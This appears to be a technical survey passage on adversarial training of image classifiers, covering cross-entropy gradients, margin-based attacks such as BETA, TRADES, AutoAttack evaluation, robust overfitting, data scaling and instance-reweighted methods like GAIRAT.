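For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is the true one, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). If the third class is the true one, it is (0.67, 0.24, −0.91). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others. The absolute values of the entries add up to 2(1 − p_y), so this sum is proportional to the total probability the network gives to the wrong classes.

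The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true-class logit has magnitude 1 − p_y, where p_y is the true-class probability. It is therefore 90 times larger for an example with a true-class probability of 0.10 than for one with a probability of 0.99. If the probability falls further, from 0.10 to 0.001, the magnitude rises only from 0.90 to 0.999. Cross-entropy thus gives hard examples much more weight than easy ones, but gives nearly equal weight to all the examples that the network gets badly wrong.

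The attack increases the gradient because it lowers p_y, the probability of the true class. For the two-pixel classifier, 1 − p_y is 0.31 at the clean input and 0.52 at the perturbed one. The gradient stays small for examples that the model still classifies correctly with high confidence under attack, and is large for those that the attack easily causes it to misclassify.

This relation is exact only for the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient for the parameters is

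$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - e_y)$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to θ. Two examples with the same probabilities can have different effects on the parameters if their logits respond differently to changes in θ. Examples can also cancel each other out when their gradients point in opposite directions.

Two studies of the parameter updates also found that adversarial training is uneven across examples. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* analyses a multi-step attack in a simplified setting and concludes that, compared with ordinary training, adversarial training tends to exponentially amplify the influence of inputs with large gradients. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei et al., 2022) found that it makes the gradients larger and more variable. The paper's optimiser, ENGM, regulates how much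 each example contributes to the batch's gradient. ENGM improved a range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and it reduced robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy on test data.

Cross-entropy already gives hard examples more influence than easy ones, even when every example has the same weight. An explicit weight multiplies this influence, so giving hard examples more weight increases the difference.

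### The objection to a shared loss

In standard adversarial training, PGD raises the cross-entropy and the parameter update lowers it. This makes training a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains, the trainer loses. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the two should have different objectives.

The trainer and the attacker both care about classification error, which is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Because this error jumps between two values, it has no useful gradient, so both use cross-entropy instead. This substitution is sound for the trainer because cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error. A network that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The scaled loss is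 therefore at least 1 for every error, and it is never negative. If the trainer reduces its average to 0.1, the error rate can be at most 10%. But an attacker who increases the scaled loss has no guarantee of causing an error.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs. In a ten-class version, the first gives a probability of 0.11 to the true class, 0.09 to a second class and 0.10 to each of the other eight. The second gives 0.49 to the true class, 0.51 to one wrong class and 0 to the rest. Only the second is a misclassification. Yet the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first and fails to find the misclassification.

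The paper adds that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires ever more classes. With K classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least 1/K, so any loss above log K means an error. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 2.30, and only losses between 0.69 and 2.30 can occur with both correct and incorrect predictions. With two classes this range disappears, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the logit margin.

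The paper also gives a complete classifier for which the cross-entropy attack fails. It has two inputs and three classes, with the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct, and the attacker may move the point (0, −1) by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, the loss is 0.97, and the prediction is still right. If the attacker moves diagonally instead, the logits become about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.92. The attack fails because cross-entropy depends on how close both wrong logits are to the correct one, while a misclassification needs only one of them to exceed it.

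This second example depends on the Euclidean limit. In an ℓ∞ box that let each coordinate change by up to 0.8, the attacker could change both coordinates by the full amount at once, and both attacks would find the error. Experiments would be needed to measure how often PGD misses errors on real images for this reason.

### Attacking the margin

Robey and colleagues propose an alternative, the best targeted attack (BETA). For each wrong class j, it searches for the perturbation that maximises z_j − z_y, the amount by which class j outscores the true class. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. An adversarial example exists exactly when some perturbation makes this difference positive for some class, so an attacker who could find the true maximum would never miss one. BETA can miss one because it uses a gradient search, which can stop at a local maximum.

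In the training loop, BETA replaces the call to PGD, but the trainer still updates the parameters to lower the mean cross-entropy on perturbed inputs.

Margin-based attacks already existed. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues introduced the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, which also uses the network's output on the clean image to find better directions, and used it for both training and testing. Mądry and colleagues had tested their CIFAR-10 network with a margin loss designed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The network's accuracy was 46.8% against 30 steps of that attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of ordinary PGD, so changing the loss did not by itself make the attack stronger. Their margin attack, unlike BETA, did not go through the wrong classes one at a time.

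As a test of robustness, a 30-step version of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast on average. But APGD-T, a component of AutoAttack that also targets individual wrong classes, did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. The results are good evidence for targeting classes separately, but not for preferring BETA to existing attacks that do this.

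Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255. They tested each network with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, since its true robust accuracy cannot be higher. The "best" checkpoint is the saved version of the network that did best on held-out data during training.

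| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps each, BETA training is 4.7 points ahead of PGD training at the last checkpoint but only 0.7 points ahead at the best one. Against ten-step PGD alone, BETA's best checkpoint is behind PGD's, at 45.67% compared with 46.74%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding robust overfitting, and saving the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained network already provides most of it. The amount of overfitting also depends on the attack used for testing. Between its best and last checkpoints, the PGD-trained network lost 6.8 points against ten-step PGD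 but only 1.7 against APGD.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the mismatched loss causes robust overfitting. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because BETA also uses many more search steps than PGD. Ten-step BETA takes ten gradient steps for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, or 90 per image, while PGD takes ten. Some of the improvement may come from the additional search rather than the margin objective.

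### Objectives that keep the clean images

Some methods that people also call adversarial training have a different objective for the trainer. The simplest mixes the losses on clean and perturbed inputs:

$$c\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-c)\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used c = 0.5 with a one-step attack, while standard adversarial training uses c = 0, which leaves out the clean loss. Training with c = 0 still accounts for clean images because the attacker may choose the unaltered image. The worst-case loss is therefore never lower than the clean loss, and a network with a low robust loss must also have a low clean loss. A mixture gives clean accuracy extra importance, but it no longer minimises the robust risk itself. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) recommends a mixture for large perturbation radii, on the grounds that training only on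 perturbed inputs can distort the loss surface and lose information about the original data.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines the clean cross-entropy with a penalty on changes in the network's output:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

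Here p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities for the clean image, p(x+δ) is the one for the perturbed image, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If an attack changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), it swaps the probabilities of the first two classes, and the divergence is 0.42. With β = 6 and the first class as the true one, the TRADES loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.42, or about 2.93. Standard adversarial training would use only the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, which is 1.41.

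The label appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most, whether or not the original output was right. The search has to start slightly away from the clean image because the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero.

If the clean output is held fixed, the gradient of the TRADES divergence penalty with respect to the perturbed image's logits is p(x+δ) − p(x), whereas the gradient in standard adversarial training is p(x+δ) − e_y. The penalty therefore pulls the perturbed output towards the clean output rather than towards complete certainty in the true class. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.67 on the clean image, the penalty pulls the perturbed probability towards 0.67 as well. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the penalty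 pulls the perturbed output towards the same mistake, and only the clean cross-entropy term pushes against it.

Robey and colleagues included TRADES in their comparison, with ten attack steps and a trade-off parameter of 5. At the best checkpoint, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 81.64% and a lowest robust accuracy of 43.34%, both slightly below PGD training. At the last checkpoint, its lowest robust accuracy was 40.97%, about 1.5 points above PGD training.

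## How unweighted adversarial training performs

Standard adversarial training is one of the few early defences that stronger attacks have not broken. Papers report robust accuracies for it on CIFAR-10 that differ by ten points or more. Much of that variation comes from the attack used for testing, when training stops, and the size of the network and its training set, rather than from the training loss.

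### How researchers measure robustness

A common test is PGD-20, which takes 20 steps to raise the cross-entropy. But PGD on cross-entropy can miss adversarial examples even when they are easy to find.

Suppose a network produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for an image of the first class, and its designer multiplies every logit by 1,000. The predictions stay the same, so the same adversarial examples still work. But the probability of the true class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the image.

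Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence. Almost every entry in the network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. Without the division, the network's accuracy was 79.67% under a refined version of PGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full set of attacks.

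The loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed, usually abbreviated to CW, uses the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It is positive when the network misclassifies the input, and its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. In tables of results, "CW" often means an attack that takes PGD steps on this loss.

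The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by a second gap between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class as the true one, the DLR is (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5.

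They also replaced PGD's fixed step size with an adaptive one. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set intervals. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
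- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, also for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries to the network and searches at random, without gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because each one can fail badly on some networks. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had an accuracy of 89.48% under APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four together reduced it to 18.50% because different attacks succeeded on different images.

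Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. They also compared losses and step sizes on the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best fixed-step PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. APGD, which adapts its step size, reduced it only to 54.00% with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

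### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points at a radius of 0.3. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% against FGSM. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack radius passed 0.3, the radius used in training.

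CIFAR-10 was much harder. Mądry and colleagues called their network's robustness there, 45.8% under PGD-20, "still far from satisfactory".

Attacks reduced accuracy much less when they were computed without access to this network. Seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients. When Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy instead, the original network classified 64.2% of the images correctly. With perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network, it classified 86.0% correctly, almost as many as without an attack.

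The 2017 results have held up fairly well. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the group's released MNIST network from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%, and that of its CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several newer defences lost more than 30 percentage points in the same tests. Croce and Hein observed that several methods claimed to be the most robust were much less robust than standard adversarial training.

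Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one must keep the whole box around the image on that side, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" examines how network size affects PGD training. The MNIST experiments started with a small network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained with PGD they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on perturbed training images fell. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with layers ten times as wide also fitted the perturbed images better than the original ResNet.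 Some later work on weighting starts from the observation that networks can lack the capacity to fit perturbed images.

### Robust overfitting

A network that fits its perturbed training images better can still become less robust on new ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group with a wide ResNet and tracked its accuracy over 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

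Robust accuracy on the test set jumped soon after the first learning rate cut, reaching 56.8% against ten-step PGD. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it did not reveal the decline in robustness.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. Ordinary deep networks rarely behave this way, and researchers commonly train them for as long as they can. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, even when the attack is the same as in training, whereas a stronger attack on the training images is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting.

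The decline occurred on every dataset they tried. Their results for ℓ∞ attacks, converted here from error rates to accuracies, were as follows:

| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is less clear than the others because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, its final accuracy varied widely between epochs, and its clean accuracy also fell.

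Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they produced lower peaks than a sudden cut. Wider networks had higher best and final robust accuracy, but a gap between best and final accuracy remained. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD, whose accuracy against PGD-20 peaked just after the learning rate fell at epoch 100 and then dropped.

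Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping as the remedy. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself would have given 53.3%, only 0.2 percentage points more.

They compared early stopping with several standard treatments for overfitting. Cutout, which masks part of each training image, ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 50.9%, and a tuned penalty on large parameters ended at only 44.8%. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved on early stopping, reaching 59.8% when the two were combined.

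### Why the checkpoint matters when comparing losses

A new training loss may appear to beat the standard one only because its checkpoint comes from earlier in training. The published code for TRADES, for example, cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran it for 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the cut was the best, so the short schedule had in effect stopped training early.

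With the same attack for both methods, their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

TRADES leads PGD by 6.4 points when its best checkpoint is compared with PGD's final one, but PGD leads by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoints. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer algorithms of the time.

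Using the final checkpoint for every method does not solve the problem, because a loss that slows robust overfitting will look better at the end of training even if its peak robust accuracy is no higher. This explains most of BETA's advantage over PGD. Slower overfitting may still benefit someone who cannot monitor training.

More recent results are also sensitive to the choice of checkpoint. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight training methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. At their best checkpoints, all eight scored between 45.16% and 48.80% under AutoAttack, a spread of 3.6 points. Standard adversarial training lost 5.0 points between its best checkpoint and its last. A claimed gain of one or two points from a new loss is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the checkpoints for both methods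 were chosen in the same way.

### More data and larger networks

The largest improvements since 2017 have come from training bigger networks on far more images. Researchers first added real photographs from other collections, and later added images generated by diffusion models, which start from a random pattern and gradually remove noise. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used generated images to reach 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

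Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a wide ResNet on 300 million generated images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training still used ten-step PGD at the usual radius, but with the TRADES loss instead of plain cross-entropy on perturbed images.

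To find out how much further this approach could go, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants, while B′ and E′ also depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E′ remains however large they become, but better generated images reduce it.

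The best balance between network size and data also depends on image quality. With good images, ten times as much computation calls for about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images in the study, the same increase calls for 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people reach about the same accuracy on images perturbed by AutoAttack, because roughly 10% of those images no longer look like their original class. Robust risk assumes that a change within the radius never alters the correct label, but at a radius of 8/255 this seems to be false for those images. The human study was small, so the 10% is a rough estimate.

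Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. They argue that much of any further progress will have to come from better training algorithms and network designs.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised the figure to 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They describe the result as 3.9 points above the previous record, but they compare it with a network that scored 71.07%. It is 1.3 points above Bartoldson's network.

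Wu and colleagues also varied the proportion of generated images while keeping the network and the number of epochs the same. Accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.85% with CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated, and 73.56% when all of them were. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to about 94.4% in both cases. Some of the improvement probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, because they did not use early stopping and the network without generated images trained on the same 50,000 images for 1,000 epochs.

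With plenty of generated data, longer training helped instead of hurting. A medium-sized transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000. A larger network trained for 2,000 epochs reached 72.17%, and training it for 10,000 epochs set the record.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, still ranked Bartoldson's 73.71% network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it also ranked first in June. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 networks for this threat model date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard does not include the 2025 transformer.

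The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It takes Bartoldson's trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. An attack adapted to that operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. AutoAttack can therefore overstate robustness too, especially when a defence interferes with the gradients.

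Two other techniques improve robustness without extra images. Both concern the network's parameters, also called weights, and neither changes how much each example counts. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it for testing. At each update, Bartoldson and colleagues combined 99.5% of the old average with 0.5% of the new parameters. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by about six points.

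Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, perturbs the parameters as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the perturbed images. It computes the gradient at the shifted parameters and applies it to the original ones. This favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change a little. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists the method's accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 81.11% on clean images and 50.09% under AutoAttack.

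Scores near 50% and scores near 75% thus come from very different experiments. Most comparisons of training losses use a small network and only the original CIFAR-10 images, so scores near 50% are the right baseline for their results.

### The standard method as a baseline

Researchers still use standard adversarial training as the baseline for new methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to networks trained this way and reports a 4.99% improvement for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against an ensemble of attacks. Others start from TRADES, including Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) in *MemLoss*. They store the perturbed images from earlier epochs and add a penalty when the network's outputs on them differ from its outputs on the clean images. In a two-dimensional example, they found that a network could lose its resistance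 to one epoch's perturbations while training on the next epoch's.

Liu and colleagues address a similar instability by limiting how far the parameters move in each epoch. At the end of epoch n, they combine the old parameters with the new ones:

$$\theta'_n = \lambda\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The old parameters have a share of 18% after the first epoch and 93% after epoch 120. Ordinary weight averaging leaves the training run itself alone, whereas here the next epoch starts from the combined parameters. The full method also has a penalty that keeps the relative sizes of the logits similar on clean and perturbed images. Its results with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

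| Method and checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best | 84.28% | 50.29% | 49.31% | 46.33% |
| Standard, final | 85.62% | 45.86% | 43.25% | 41.36% |
| Interpolation with penalty, best | 80.96% | 53.74% | 51.72% | 48.80% |
| Interpolation with penalty, final | 82.84% | 52.81% | 50.49% | 47.97% |

Under AutoAttack, the new method's accuracy is 6.6 points higher at the final checkpoint and 2.5 points higher at the best one, where its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Most of its advantage at the final checkpoint again comes from protection against robust overfitting.

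The choice of attack matters just as much in their experiments with a wide ResNet. Interpolation without the penalty raised accuracy against PGD-20 from 48.77% to 52.80%, but accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger test, rose only from 47.78% to 48.35%. Adding the penalty brought AutoAttack accuracy to 53.83%, but interpolation with the older TRADES loss reached 53.73%, so the new penalty offers almost no improvement over TRADES on this network.

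## What a weight on the loss changes when the attack is fixed

In any single update, weights on the loss change how much influence each perturbed input has, but not the perturbed inputs themselves.

### The weighted objective

For a batch of m images, let δᵢ be the perturbation that PGD returns for image i. The trainer then minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = m$$

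In standard adversarial training, every weight is 1. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed a weighted method called GAIRAT, whose weights must average 1 over the training set. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) writes the objective with weights that add up to 1, which differs only by a constant factor. Both methods give larger weights to images near the decision boundary.

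Suppose a batch contains two images, and under attack the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true-class logit has a magnitude of one minus that probability, which is 0.1 for the first image and 0.7 for the second. The second image's gradient is therefore seven times as large before any weighting. Weights of 0.2 and 1.8 change the magnitudes to 0.02 and 1.26, a ratio of 63. Equalizing them would require weights of 1.75 and 0.25, which favour the easy image. These figures apply to the logits, not directly to the parameters.

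*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* accepts that the loss already treats examples differently, but argues that adversarial training also needs explicit weights. Training on the highest-loss inputs teaches the network to avoid high losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which examples matter. The paper calls this the "blocking effect". If this effect is strong, the pulls of easy and hard images will be closer together than 0.1 and 0.7, and a weight can restore some of the difference.

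### Why the perturbation stays the same

Let w be a positive number that does not depend on δ. For any two allowed perturbations, the one with the higher loss also has the higher weighted loss. Weighting therefore leaves their ranking unchanged, and the worst perturbation is the same:

$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; w\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

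PGD may not find the exact maximum, but a positive weight w leaves its steps unchanged too. The gradient of the weighted loss is w times the original gradient, so every entry keeps its sign. From the same starting point, the first step and the clipping are therefore identical, so the second step begins at the same image, and the same holds for all K steps. If w is zero, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, but the image then contributes nothing to the training update anyway.

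Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the same property to compare two losses. Their soft logit margin is

$$\log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of the loss −log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) multiplied by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. The multiplier changes with the image but is always positive, so PGD, which uses only the gradient's direction, takes the same steps on either loss.

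Weights on the loss affect later perturbations even when the attack procedure stays the same, because a weighted update produces a different network from an unweighted one, and PGD then attacks that network. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives some pixel a coefficient of 0.1. An update on one image alone would raise the coefficient by 0.2, and an update on another alone would lower it by 0.2. With equal weights, the changes cancel and the coefficient stays at 0.1. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the average change is −0.16, so the coefficient becomes −0.06 and PGD now moves that pixel in the opposite direction.

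### Weights that depend on the attack's result

The proof does not cover a weight that changes with δ. One of the weights that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose depends on the network's probabilities for the perturbed image. GAIRAT's weight depends on the least-steps count κ, the number of PGD steps needed before the network misclassifies the image. With such weights, maximising the weighted loss can give a different result from maximising the loss and then weighting it:

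$$\max_{\delta}\; w(\delta)\,L(\delta) \;\ge\; w(\delta^*)\,L(\delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} L(\delta)$$

For example, suppose there are three classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The weight is 1 minus the gap between the true class's probability and the highest other probability.

| Perturbation | Probabilities, true class first | Loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
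|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.40, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

PGD on the plain loss selects A, while an attack on the weighted loss would select B. Both GAIRAT and the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues run the attack on the plain loss, then calculate the weight and update the parameters. In this example they would train on A, which has a weighted loss of 1.07, although B has a weighted loss of 1.10.

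Attacking the weighted loss directly would not always help. If the weight were p_y, which favours easy examples, the weighted loss would be p_y log(1/p_y). This is highest when p_y is about 0.37, so the attacker would have no reason to push p_y lower. Keeping the weight out of the attack avoids this problem.

### Gradients through the weight

A weight that depends on the network's output also depends on θ, so the gradient of the weighted loss has two terms:

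$$\nabla_\theta (wL) = w\,\nabla_\theta L + L\,\nabla_\theta w$$

The trainer can keep both terms of the gradient or treat the weight as a constant, which removes the second term. This choice can reverse the direction of training. For example, suppose the weight is p_y, the model's probability for the true class, and p_y is 0.3. If the weight is treated as a constant, the update raises p_y, as it should. If the gradient also flows through the weight, the update lowers p_y, because lowering p_y reduces the weighted loss p_y log(1/p_y) when p_y is below about 0.37.

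With a weight of 1 − p_y, which favours hard examples, the two gradient terms point in the same direction, but the second still changes how much each example contributes relative to the others. For examples with p_y of 0.9 and 0.3, the gradient magnitudes at the true-class logit are 0.010 and 0.49 when the weights are treated as constants, a ratio of 49. With the full gradient, they are 0.019 and 0.74, a ratio of 38.

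Treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient makes little difference for GAIRAT, because κ is a whole number and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same. It matters more for the weights of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which vary smoothly with the network's output. Their algorithm calculates the weights in a separate step before the update, which suggests that they are constants, but its notation leaves this unclear.

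### Normalisation and the learning rate

GAIRAT's objective fixes the average weight over the whole training set, but its algorithm divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the current batch. An image's final weight therefore depends on the other images in its batch. For example, an image with a raw weight of 0.5 in a batch of four gets 2.5 times the batch's average weight if the other three have raw weights of 0.1, but 0.57 times the average if they have raw weights of 1. Every batch also has the same total weight, whether its images are mostly hard or mostly easy. These effects are smaller in large batches, whose average difficulty varies less.

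Without a fixed total, the weights would also scale the effective learning rate. Doubling every weight would double the length of each step of plain stochastic gradient descent and halve the strength of any unweighted penalty relative to the loss.

But the size of the gradient can still change when the total weight is fixed. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average pull is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.64 with weights of 0.2 and 1.8. If both images pull the parameters in the same direction, the weighted step is 60% longer. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for weighted and unweighted training therefore cannot separate the effect of favouring hard examples from that of taking longer steps. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would help.

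### Changing the perturbation instead

Some related methods treat examples differently by changing the attack. Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image its own perturbation radius, equal to the estimated distance from the image to the nearest misclassified point. MMA runs PGD, then searches along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the prediction changes. The network trains on that point and the clean image. If the network misclassifies the clean image, MMA uses only the clean loss.

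A larger weight on a hard example does not guarantee that the decision boundary will move away from it. When an image is further than ε from the boundary, lowering its worst loss within ε raises a lower bound on its distance from the boundary. When the image is closer than ε, training lowers the loss at points already beyond the boundary, and the boundary may move toward the image or away from it.

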